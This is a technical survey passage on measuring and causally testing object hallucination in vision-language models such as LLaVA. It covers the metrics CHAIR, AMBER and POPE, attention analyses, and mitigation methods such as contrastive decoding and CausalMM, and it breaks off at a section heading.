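# Causal tests of spurious visual features in vision-language model attention, and ways to remove their influence

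## What a vision-language model attends to, and what counts as a spurious feature

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Its best-studied error is object hallucination: the model names an object that is not in the image, or answers yes when asked whether it is there. These errors are seldom random. A model is more likely to report a nonexistent microwave in a kitchen than on a beach, so something in the image, or in what the model learned about images in training, makes the wrong word more likely. To find the cause, researchers paint over part of the image, delete some of the vectors that encode it, or block the paths along which information moves inside the model, and then check whether the hallucination disappears.

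### From picture to next word

Most of these experiments use open models, because changing a model's internals requires access to its weights. They usually study LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by connecting the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to the language model Vicuna through a single trainable matrix. For its successor, LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, raised the input resolution to 336 by 336 pixels and replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network.

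A photograph shows a kitchen with a stove, a worktop and a round pale spot on the worktop, but no microwave. The encoder cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, in 24 rows of 24. Its 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) turn each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The connecting network, or projector, then maps each vector into the language model's word-vector space, where each vector has 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The results are the 576 image tokens. Because the encoder's layers mix information from across the picture, the token for a patch of worktop may also carry information about the stove next to it.

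The image tokens come before the user's question in the input, and the model generates its answer after the question, one word at a time. Each of the language model's layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version) updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the last token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, chooses a word, appends it to the input and runs again. So when "microwave" is a candidate for the next word, the input already includes the words the model has generated, such as "a kitchen with a stove and a".

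The first of two training stages trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions. The second trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates without seeing the images, which is one way plausible but absent objects could enter the training text.

Inside a layer, information moves by attention. Each attention head computes how much token $t$ takes from token $j$:

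$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + m_{tj})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d} + m_{ti})}$$

Here $q_t$ is a query vector computed from the receiving token, $k_j$ is a key vector computed from the sending token, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The mask $m_{tj}$ is 0 for tokens up to position $t$ and minus infinity for later ones, so no token receives anything from the tokens after it. The head then outputs $\sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j$, a weighted sum of value vectors $v_j$, which hold the content each token sends.

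Suppose the newest token can attend to four others: a worktop patch with a score of 2, a stove patch with 1, and a wall patch and the word "kitchen" with 0 each. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the attention weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Setting the worktop's score to minus infinity reduces its weight to 0 and raises the stove's to 0.58 and the other two to 0.21 each. Because the weights always sum to 1, cutting one link this way also strengthens all the others.

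### Counting invented objects

Three measures recur in this research. The oldest is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, using a synonym list so that "woman" counts as a person, and marks an object as hallucinated if people have not recorded it for the image. CHAIR covers the 80 object classes of COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

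One captioning model generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the caption's three objects is false, so its CHAIR_I is 1/3 and its CHAIR_S is 1. A second model's caption included only a woman talking on a cell phone, so it scored 0 on both. Together, the two captions have one false object out of five, so the pooled CHAIR_I is 0.20. One of the two captions contains a false object, so the pooled CHAIR_S is 0.50.

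The second caption also shows that a model can score better on the measure by saying less. The score also depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Recent work tends to keep the prompt and length limit fixed. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 new tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR alongside recall, the share of real objects that the caption mentions.

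AMBER builds that check in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and had annotators list every visible object, down to floors and carpets. If $R$ is the set of objects in a response and $A$ the annotated set, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

A response that names six objects, five of them real, in an image with ten annotated objects has a CHAIR of 0.17 and a coverage of 0.50. AMBER averages these figures over responses instead of pooling objects across responses. It also reports the share of responses with any hallucination, and how often a model names objects that annotators had marked in advance as likely to be hallucinated. Among the nine models in the first comparison, MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0% of objects with a CHAIR of 13.6%, LLaVA-1.5 covered 51.0% with 7.8%, and GPT-4V covered 67.1% with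 4.6%. So fuller descriptions need not be less accurate, but a method that lowers both CHAIR and coverage may only have made the model name fewer objects. A second part of AMBER asks yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and their relations.

POPE, also by Li and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version takes 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. Its three splits choose the absent objects differently. The random split draws them at random, the popular split takes the most frequent objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial split takes those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts 27,000 questions in total across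 COCO and two further image collections.

The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, and the original LLaVA scored about the same F1. LLaVA-1.5 (7B) reached 87.3%, 86.1% and 84.2% on the random, popular and adversarial splits. InstructBLIP, another early model, dropped from 89.3% on the random split to 78.5% on the adversarial one. This drop suggests that models are misled by objects that usually appear with the one asked about, but POPE changes only the question, so it cannot show which part of the picture misleads them.

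Differences between the highest POPE scores deserve some suspicion. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found that label errors were unevenly spread across the subsets and that model rankings changed under the corrected labels. *SpecLook* (2026) lists 234 answers that its system gave after a single view of the image and that POPE marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them are right and 41 are discarded as ambiguous. POPE also covers only 80 object classes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a web-scale image collection for pictures in which three VLMs report an object that is absent, and found more than 950,000 across 380 object classes.

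### What makes a visual feature spurious

The idea of a spurious feature comes from image classification. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) separates core attributes, which are always part of the object, from spurious ones, which tend to appear with it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, admit that a proper definition is difficult and distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A bird feeder is a correlated feature of hummingbirds if the two often appear together although one does not imply the other. It becomes spurious once the classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful if a feeder with no bird is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird".

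Co-occurrence is too narrow a criterion for spurious features in VLMs, because a model can mistake a papaya for an apple even if the two fruits never appear in the same photograph. A spurious visual feature is better defined as something in the image that raises the probability of an answer without being evidence that the answer is true. A kitchen is some evidence that the room has a microwave, but the question is whether the picture shows one. If every surface is visible and none holds a microwave, the tiles and the stove are not evidence that the picture shows one.

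*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often a model reports an absent object when a suspected cue is in the image. It sorts images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the cue. Among images *without* the object, it subtracts the rate of yes answers without the cue from the rate with it. On COCO, LLaVA-1.6 wrongly answered yes to 21.8% of questions with the cue and 2.7% without it. For Qwen3.5, released in 2026, the figures were 6.8% and 0.3%. These gaps are at the upper end because the method reports the strongest cue it finds for each class. Photographs with a cue also differ from photographs without it in many other ways, so the cue may not account for the whole gap.

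### Three sources of a wrong word

One source of error is a region that looks like a different object. The model writes "bowl" because the round pale patch on the worktop resembles one. Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, describe a model that reported apples and oranges at a fruit stand, when the image tokens behind the error lay on a papaya. In such cases, the rest of the scene may hardly matter.

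A companion object, unlike a look-alike, is linked to the absent object because the two usually appear together. Nothing in the kitchen looks like a microwave, but kitchens with stoves and worktops usually have one. In another example from Che and colleagues, when a model mentions a baseball glove that isn't in the image, the word can draw on the region that shows the baseball. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask image regions in *Same Attention, Different Truths* and find both look-alike and contextual errors.

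A text prior can lead a model to report an object without any visual evidence. Hosseini and colleagues gave models entirely black pictures and asked about COCO objects. Qwen2-VL answered yes 5.5% of the time and Llama-3.2 4.0%, while LLaVA-1.6 never did. In captions, the prior also draws on the words the model has already written, which make some continuations more likely. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where there was no fork. A language model trained on captions alone ranked "fork" first at that point, while an image classifier did not have it among its top predictions. Contrastive decoding tries to reduce this prior's influence by subtracting the scores of a deliberately impaired run from the normal scores.

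The microwave can belong to either of the last two cases. The stove's image tokens may raise the score of "microwave" directly, or they may only lead the model to write "kitchen", which then raises the score. The caption is the same either way, so we need some causal vocabulary to distinguish the two.

### Causes, in the kitchen

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, written do(A = a). Replacing the kitchen in a photograph with an office while leaving everything else alone is an intervention, unlike collecting office photographs from the web. The counterfactual is the output the model would have given for the same case if only that variable had been different. In medicine, nobody can observe the counterfactual, because a patient cannot both take and not take the drug. With a model, a researcher can observe it by fixing the weights and the randomness and running the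 edited input.

A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither causes the other. For example, a kitchen scene can be a confounder because it tends to include both tiled walls and oven doors, which look somewhat like microwaves. If the oven doors lead a model to report microwaves that aren't there, tiles will still predict these errors, and comparing tiled with untiled photographs will wrongly suggest that the tiles cause them. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the co-occurrence patterns of the training data as the confounder, because these patterns shape both the images and how the model tends to answer. They try to break the link by painting an unusual object into the picture.

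A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Here the picture is the cause, the word "kitchen" in the half-written caption is the mediator, and the probability that "microwave" comes next is the effect. A researcher can set picture and caption separately, by feeding the model a caption it did not write. Suppose that the four combinations give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

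| | Caption so far says "kitchen" | Caption so far says "office" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen picture | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Office picture | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Changing the picture from an office to a kitchen, and the caption with it, gives the total effect of the kitchen, 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Changing only the picture, with the caption kept at "office", gives the direct effect, 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. Changing only the word in the caption gives the indirect effect, 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13.

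The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.23, less than the total effect of 0.28, because the picture and the word reinforce each other. If we instead start from the kitchen picture and remove only the word, the indirect effect is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. Removing something from a complete run and adding it to a bare run can therefore give different effect sizes for the same path, even though both measurements are correct.

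### Why a high attention weight is not yet a cause

An attention weight alone doesn't show how much an image token contributed to a word, because a head's output depends on both the weight and the token's value vector. Suppose a heat map shows strong attention from the word "microwave" to a stretch of worktop. If the worktop's value vector contains nothing that raises the score of "microwave", a weight of 0.61 contributes nothing to that score, while a weight of 0.08 on another token may determine it. Che and colleagues also found that in most layers of LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image concentrates on a few tokens with no clear connection to the object in question, a pattern known as an attention sink.

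There is also a confounder inside the network, the newest token's current vector, which generates the query and is also passed on to the output. If earlier layers have already moved this vector toward "microwave", it can both produce the word and generate a query that happens to match the worktop. The heat map then shows a by-product of that earlier shift. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect something similar in their contextual cases, and they find that the model attends to the image about equally strongly for real and hallucinated objects.

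An older result supports this. Rohrbach and colleagues took a captioning model with learned attention and replaced the attention with a plain average over image regions. The share of captions with hallucinations rose only from 10.8% to 14.2%. When they also removed the spatial features that the attention had used, the share was 25.7%. These were small recurrent networks, each retrained after the change, so the numbers do not carry over to today's VLMs. But they show that a benefit attributed to attention can come from the features it operates on.

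### Where one can intervene

Interventions range from editing the input image to changing how the model is trained. In the simplest case, a researcher can paint out a stove and check whether the model still reports a microwave. This needs no access to the weights and the result is easy to interpret, but the edit can make the image itself unusual. When Hosseini and colleagues dropped the patches that showed the object asked about, Qwen2-VL affirmed the missing COCO object 15.1% of the time even where the spurious cue was weak, compared with 1.8% on natural photographs without the object. They attributed this to the unusual input.

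At the next level, a researcher can zero the image tokens after the encoder has run. The encoder has already mixed the patches by then, so zeroing the stove's tokens does not remove every trace of the stove. At the level of attention links, the tokens stay in place and the researcher blocks only the path from, say, the stove to the newest word, in some or all layers. The level above that is components, such as single heads or layers. Activation patching copies a component's output from the kitchen run into the office run. If this makes "microwave" more likely, that output carried some of the effect.

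Training changes the model more lastingly than the other interventions. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM PaliGemma on the misleading images their search had found, and it hallucinated less. However, fine-tuning provides the least evidence about the mechanism because it can alter many weights at once.

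## What attention weights show without an intervention

A common explanation of object hallucination is that the model attends too little to the image while it generates a word, and its language prior supplies an object that is not there. If so, this low attention to the image should be visible in the attention weights of an unmodified model as it writes captions.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, made the measurement that later papers build on. They had LLaVA-1.5 (7B) describe 2,000 COCO photographs in detail and sorted the object words into 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For each word and each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they added up the attention weights on all $n$ image tokens to get the visual attention ratio. They then averaged this ratio over the $H$ heads of a layer and summed it over layers 5 to 18:

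$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad \text{SVAR}_{5-18} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}$$

If the heads put a fifth of their weight on the image in each of these 14 layers, the sum is 2.8. Real objects had higher sums on average than hallucinated ones. As a detector, the sum reached an AUROC of 74%, so it ranked a randomly chosen real object above a randomly chosen hallucinated one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

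A small classifier that received each head's ratio separately reached 90.2% with the same layers. But it also reached 89.6% with layers 0 to 4, which come before the stage where Jiang and colleagues think visual information reaches the word. Because the early layers work almost as well, the signal may come from something that affects attention throughout the model, such as the word's position in the caption.

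Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (AIR), divide the total attention that text tokens receive by the total that image tokens receive. In LLaVA-1.5 this ratio averages 2.4. It is 5.1 in the 20 heads that contribute most to hallucinated words and 1.5 in the 20 that contribute least, so text gets about 84% of the attention in the first group and 60% in the second.

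Sun and colleagues also define an imbalance for single tokens, which is a token's share of the attention divided by its share of the information about the next word. A value near 1 means the token gets attention in proportion to its usefulness. In one caption, a line break scored 98, and the hallucinated words "car" and "vehicles" came soon after it. They report that, across four models, at least one token with a high imbalance typically appears in the 15 tokens before a hallucination.

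### Position and repetition

Image attention falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects average attention, using captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 5,000 COCO images. It averaged the attention in layers 5 to 18 over all heads and the 20 most attended image patches. Over all words, image attention was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones, as in the earlier work. But when words at the same position in the caption were compared, it was as high or higher for hallucinated objects at most positions. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

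The model also attends more to the image when it first names an object than when it names it again. It often names real objects repeatedly but usually names a hallucinated one only once, so at any given position a larger share of the hallucinated words are first mentions, which raises their average attention to the image. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

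In the invented numbers below, image attention depends only on a word's position and whether it is a first mention, so it is the same for real and hallucinated words that match on both. These numbers still reproduce the whole pattern.

| | Image attention | Real words (of 100) | Hallucinated words (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, first mention | 0.30 | 48 | 18 |
| Early, repeat | 0.20 | 32 | 2 |
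| Late, first mention | 0.15 | 4 | 64 |
| Late, repeat | 0.10 | 16 | 16 |

Averaged over all 100 words, real objects get 0.23 and hallucinated ones 0.17, so hallucinated objects seem to get less attention. Within each position group, they seem to get more. The averages for real and hallucinated objects are 0.26 and 0.29 among early words, and 0.11 and 0.14 among late words. Both differences come entirely from the mix of words.

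Zohrabi and colleagues did not repeat the earlier measurement exactly, since they averaged over the 20 most attended patches instead of summing over all image tokens. But results from other layers do not support a shortage of image attention for hallucinated mentions either. In the last ten layers, hallucinated first mentions sometimes received more image attention than real ones, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found little difference in layers 20 to 27.

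Comparing words at the same position has a more serious limit. If late words are unreliable because image attention fades, then attention is a mediator between position and hallucination, and holding position fixed would remove much of the variation that causes the errors. The result counts against the idea that, at a given point in a caption, the words with less image attention are the invented ones, but it leaves open whether the general decline causes errors. Testing this requires changing the attention while keeping the word's position fixed.

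### What "causal correlation" rests on

Sun and colleagues write that attention imbalance has a "strong causal correlation" with hallucination, but they mainly intervened on whole heads, not on the imbalance. To rank the heads, they removed one at a time and checked whether the probability of hallucinated words fell more than that of real words. This is good evidence that the top 20 heads promote hallucinated words. It doesn't show that the heads do so because they favor text, since removing a head removes everything it contributes, whichever tokens it attended to. The ratio of 5.1 is an observation about the heads this test selected.

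The finding about single tokens involves no intervention, and position in the caption could explain it. A line break starts a new paragraph, so the words after it come later in the caption, where hallucinations are more common. The 15-token pattern would also be more informative if compared with the share of real objects that follow an over-attended token.

The remedy, AIR, comes closest to testing the imbalance itself. When one of the 20 heads gives text too much attention, AIR multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. This step alone lowered CHAIR_S from 51.8% to 32.1% and CHAIR_I from 13.7% to 9.9%. But the formula does not rescale the weights to sum to 1 afterward. In a head with a ratio of 5.1, the total falls to about 0.66, so the improvement may come from the head contributing less. The removal test had already shown that silencing these heads makes hallucinated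 words less likely. Shrinking the text and image weights by the same factor would help to separate the two explanations. The evidence supports a correlation between imbalance and hallucination, and Sun and colleagues also call it a correlation in their conclusion.

### Tokens that draw attention and carry little

Another weakness of summing image attention is that much of the weight can go to attention sinks, which hold almost no information about the picture. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that the sinks in LLaVA-1.5 are the same image tokens whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Their vectors have extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, as does the vector for the marker that opens every input, which is a well-known sink in language models.

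Kang and colleagues classify a token as a sink if the larger of the two values is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. At that threshold, the value accounts for about a tenth of the squared length of a 4,096-number vector. When they removed the sinks, the model performed about as well as before.

The sinks seem to arise in the language model. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the tokens that stand out in the vision encoder get little attention later. The tokens that become sinks are nearly the same across images, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer, so they can carry little information about any particular image.

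Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, identified such tokens differently, using the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate vector with the model's output layer to see which word it is closest to. An ordinary image token covering a phone decodes to nonsense in the early layers and to "phone" after about layer 20. Some background tokens, which the paper calls inert, instead decode to the same meaningless string, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer. In 500 images there were about eight inert tokens per image, or 1.5% of all image tokens. Of these, 74.9% were among the 5% of tokens that received the most attention, compared with 4.0% of normal tokens. By these counts, more than a fifth of the most attended tokens were inert.

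The two criteria overlap only partly, since the coordinate test misses 43% of the inert tokens. But masking either kind of token barely changed the F1 score on POPE. A heat map can therefore be brightest in places that have little effect on the model's answers, at least for yes/no questions.

Inert tokens are another example of a correlation that did not lead to an effective treatment. Among the 300 heads with the most image attention, inert tokens receive a larger share of that attention when the model writes a hallucinated word. Chen and colleagues conclude that the lost grounding leads to hallucination. But when they added a penalty on attention to inert tokens to their own mitigation method, CHAIR_S did not improve from 18.2%, and was between 19.0% and 20.2% with the penalty. Either the inert tokens are a by-product of whatever goes wrong, or the method had already removed the errors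 that they cause.

### The right region under the wrong name

A model can also hallucinate while it attends to a relevant part of the picture. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs a visible object in each of 258 COCO images with a similar object that is absent, such as a newspaper with a magazine. Ten models averaged 97.4% accuracy when asked whether the visible object was there, and 77.8% when asked about the look-alike. Accuracy fell to 43.5% when the question assumed the look-alike was present, for example by asking whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half of the image. It was 72.8% when the same kind of question named an absent object that was not a look-alike.

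Explicit reasoning made the models more likely to accept the false premise. Across five models, it lowered accuracy on the hardest questions from 60.9% to 40.2%. In the newspaper example, the model first describes "a newspaper or a large magazine" on a person's lap, then drops the first possibility and reports where "the magazine" lies.

For 50 images, the same team measured how much attention the generated words gave to the patches of the real object, comparing the plain question about the look-alike with the one that presupposes the look-alike is there. With the false premise, attention per word during the reasoning was 93.1% of its level under the plain question. In the answer itself, attention was 17.4% higher than under the plain question, so the model kept attending to the newspaper while it answered about a magazine.

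The evidence that attention increases is weaker than the evidence that it persists. In the answer, mean attention rose from 0.0059 to 0.0069, but the median rose only from 0.0024 to 0.0025, so a few cases may account for most of the rise. Wang and colleagues also do not say which model they measured or whether all 50 answers were wrong. Even with perfect measurements, attention to the newspaper would be hard to interpret, because a model also needs to attend to it to answer correctly that it is not a magazine.

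### Detecting errors and choosing where to intervene

Recorded attention is still useful for spotting hallucinations. The HaloProbe detector uses attention from each head and layer separately instead of averaging across them. Its inputs are each head's mean attention to the 20 most attended patches, a measure of how evenly each head's attention is spread, and the model's confidence in its words.

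Position and repetition are such easy clues that a classifier might learn little else. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore trained their main network on data in which real and hallucinated words are equally common once these clues are fixed. Its output $f$ is the probability that a word is real under that even split. A second, smaller network estimates the same probability, $g$, from position and repetition alone. Bayes' rule combines them:

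$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

With $f = 0.7$, a word whose place in the caption gives $g = 0.9$ ends up at 0.95, and a word with $g = 0.4$ ends up at 0.61.

The full detector reached an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 82.8% when noise replaced the attention inputs, so individual heads carry information that is lost in an average over heads. But position and repetition alone, which can be measured without access to the model's internals, gave 81.7%. That is more than the 74% from summed attention, although the captions were different. The detector is also much weaker when position is a misleading cue. It was right 62.3% of the time for hallucinated words at positions 10 to 30 and real words at positions 110 to 130, compared with 52.7% for a classifier trained in the usual way.

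Such a detector can remove errors without explaining them. Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from each caption. CHAIR_S fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL, while the F1 score for mentioned objects hardly changed for either model. When the detector had no attention inputs, the LLaVA-1.5 figure was 20.0%, and when it had no position and repetition inputs, the figure was 37.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from position and repetition, which can be read from the caption itself. Zohrabi and colleagues prefer this approach to changing attention directly. In their test, an attention intervention increased the average length of the longest repeated stretch in a caption from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens.

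Attention records can also narrow down where to intervene. Chen and colleagues ranked the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5 (7B) by how much attention they give to non-inert image tokens while the model names a real object, then strengthened image attention in the top 450. CHAIR_S fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, and the F1 score for objects stayed at about 76%. When they ranked the heads by total image attention instead, CHAIR_S fell to 7.8%, but F1 dropped to 65.8% because the captions also left out real objects. Both rankings can be computed from recorded weights, but the intervention was needed to show which one kept real objects in the captions.

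## Causal diagrams and counterfactual attention

To find out what a model would have written if its attention had been different, which records of attention cannot show, researchers run the model twice on the same words, once normally and once with something disabled. They then compare the two runs' scores for the next word. Subtracting the second run's scores from the first's can also change the answer, because it favors words that depend on whatever was disabled. The best-known early method of this kind for VLMs disabled the picture, and later methods disabled attention itself.

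### Subtracting a run with a noisy picture

Contrastive decoding began with text-only models. It compares a strong "expert" model with a weaker "amateur" to amplify what the expert does well (*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a single VLM for both roles. Their method, VCD, runs the model once on the original image and once on the same image covered in random noise.

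The noisy run exposes what the model falls back on when it has little visual evidence. In one example, the picture shows a black banana among other fruit. As Leng and colleagues add noise, "black" becomes a less likely answer for the banana's color, while "yellow" and "green" become more likely. Noise also makes the model hallucinate more of the objects that are common in COCO, and more of those that usually appear with the objects in the picture. VCD then adjusts the score of every possible next word:

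$$\text{adjusted score} = \ell + \alpha\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{noise}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the word's logit with the original picture, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is its logit with the noisy one, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, usually 1. The noisy run still gives high logits to words that fit grammar and common sense, so the subtraction can penalize sensible words and promote absurd ones. To limit this, VCD discards any word whose probability with the original picture is less than a tenth of the top word's.

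On the adversarial COCO split of POPE, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 78.96% to 80.88%. The model answered yes for 83.29% of present objects, up from 72.75%. Because half of the questions concern present objects, these figures imply that it also answered yes for 21.5% of absent objects, up from 14.8%. VCD therefore raised accuracy on this split by making the model miss fewer present objects, even though it reported more absent ones. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues more generally that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination.

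Other methods impair the second run by, for example, removing the picture or adding a deceptive instruction. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) objects that VCD and similar methods do not identify a cause inside the model. A noisy picture changes the image tokens, the attention and everything after them at once.

### Replacing attention in an image classifier

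The idea of intervening on attention alone comes from image classification. Rao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification*, trained networks to distinguish similar classes, such as 200 species of birds. Each network computed features from the image, used those features to compute attention maps, and weighted the features by the maps before the final classification.

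In their causal diagram, the features $X$ affect the attention $A$, and both affect the prediction $Y$. The intervention do($A = \bar{A}$) replaces the learned maps with other maps $\bar{A}$ and leaves the features as they were. The effect of the learned attention is the difference between the two predictions:

$$Y_{\text{effect}} = Y(A, X) - Y(\text{do}(A = \bar{A}), X)$$

Rao and colleagues then trained the network to classify images from this difference as well, which rewards attention only for improving on the replacement. Accuracy on the birds rose from 89.3% to 90.6%, and the overlap between the most attended area and a box drawn around the bird rose from 54.2% to 67.4%.

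Random replacement maps gave the 90.6%, but reversed maps, which emphasize whatever the network had ignored, gave only 89.2%. Rao and colleagues suggest that learned attention beats reversed attention too easily for the network to learn much from the comparison.

### CausalMM's diagram

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this intervention to already trained VLMs. Their method, CausalMM, changes no weights. Like VCD, it uses the difference between the two runs to correct the next word.

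Its causal diagram has eight variables. The image $I$, the vision encoder's attention $A_i$ and the image tokens $T_i$ belong to the visual side. The text tokens $T_t$ and the language model's attention $A_t$ belong to the language side. $P_v$ and $P_l$ are the visual and language priors, which Zhou and colleagues describe as knowledge stored in the parameters of the encoder and the language model. $O$ is the output. The arrows are:

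$$\begin{aligned}
&I \to A_i,\quad I \to T_i,\quad P_v \to A_i,\quad P_v \to T_i,\quad A_i \to T_i,\quad T_i \to O\\
&T_t \to A_t,\quad T_t \to O,\quad P_l \to A_t,\quad P_l \to O,\quad A_t \to O
\end{aligned}$$

The language prior $P_l$ has arrows to both the attention $A_t$ and the output $O$, so it confounds the two. If the prior associates boats with the ocean, the model may attend to the water and also write "boat", even if that attention has no effect on the word. The visual prior plays the same role for the encoder's attention. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention* uses a similar diagram for its method, Owl, whereas Causal-HalBench places the confounder in the training data.

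The diagram has no arrow from the image tokens to the language model's attention. In a real VLM, image tokens do influence this attention, because they supply many of the keys that determine its weights. Replacing the "language" attention therefore also disrupts how the language model gathers information from the image, so the effect of the replacement does not measure the influence of language alone.

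### The back-door idea

A back-door path connects a supposed cause to its effect through a common cause of both. In the diagram, the path runs from attention back to the priors and from there to the output. If researchers can only observe such a system, they can remove the confounder's influence by comparing cases in which it has the same value and then averaging over its values:

$$P(o \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_m P(o \mid a, m)\,P(m)$$

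The earlier example of kitchen tiles and oven doors shows how this works. Suppose half of all photographs contain an oven door, and a model's output wrongly includes a microwave for 20% of photographs with a door and 2% of those without, whether or not there are tiles. If 80% of tiled photographs but only 20% of untiled ones contain a door, the error rates are 16.4% with tiles and 5.6% without, so tiles seem to matter. Back-door adjustment weights the cases with and without a door equally in both groups, to match their shares of all photographs. Both error rates are then 11%, and the apparent effect of the tiles disappears.

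### Four kinds of counterfactual attention

CausalMM replaces a head's attention $A$ with a counterfactual version $A^*$, written do($A = A^*$). It can do this in the encoder, the language model or both. The table shows the four replacements applied to the attention weights from the first section's example, with each row rescaled to sum to 1. The random and shuffled rows each show one possible draw.

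| | Worktop | Stove | Wall | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Random: new values from a uniform distribution | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Uniform: the same weight for each token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reversed: the largest weight minus each weight | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled: the old weights in a new order | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

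CausalMM shuffles attention only in the encoder, because word order matters in the language model. Rao and colleagues used a different shuffle, which gave one image the attention maps of another.

For each possible next word, CausalMM compares the normal logit $\ell$ with the logit $\ell_{\text{cf}}$ from the run with replaced attention:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \ell + g\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{cf}})$$

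The strength $g$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ in VCD. When CausalMM intervenes on both the encoder and the language model, it computes one difference for each and adds both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture shows an island in an empty ocean and the model has only two options, "island" and "boat". The normal run gives "island" a logit of 3.0 and "boat" 3.2, so "boat" has a 55% chance. With random attention, "island" drops to 1.0 because the model no longer picks out the land. "Boat" drops only to 2.8, because most of its score comes from the learned association between oceans and boats. With $g = 1$, the adjusted scores are 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 for "island" and 3.2 + 0.4 = 3.6 for "boat", which lowers the chance of "boat" to 20%.

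Zhou and colleagues report a similar case. For a picture of a volcanic island, LLaVA-1.5 normally described several small boats scattered across the ocean. With CausalMM, the description had no boats and mentioned a city in the background instead.

### What CausalMM achieved

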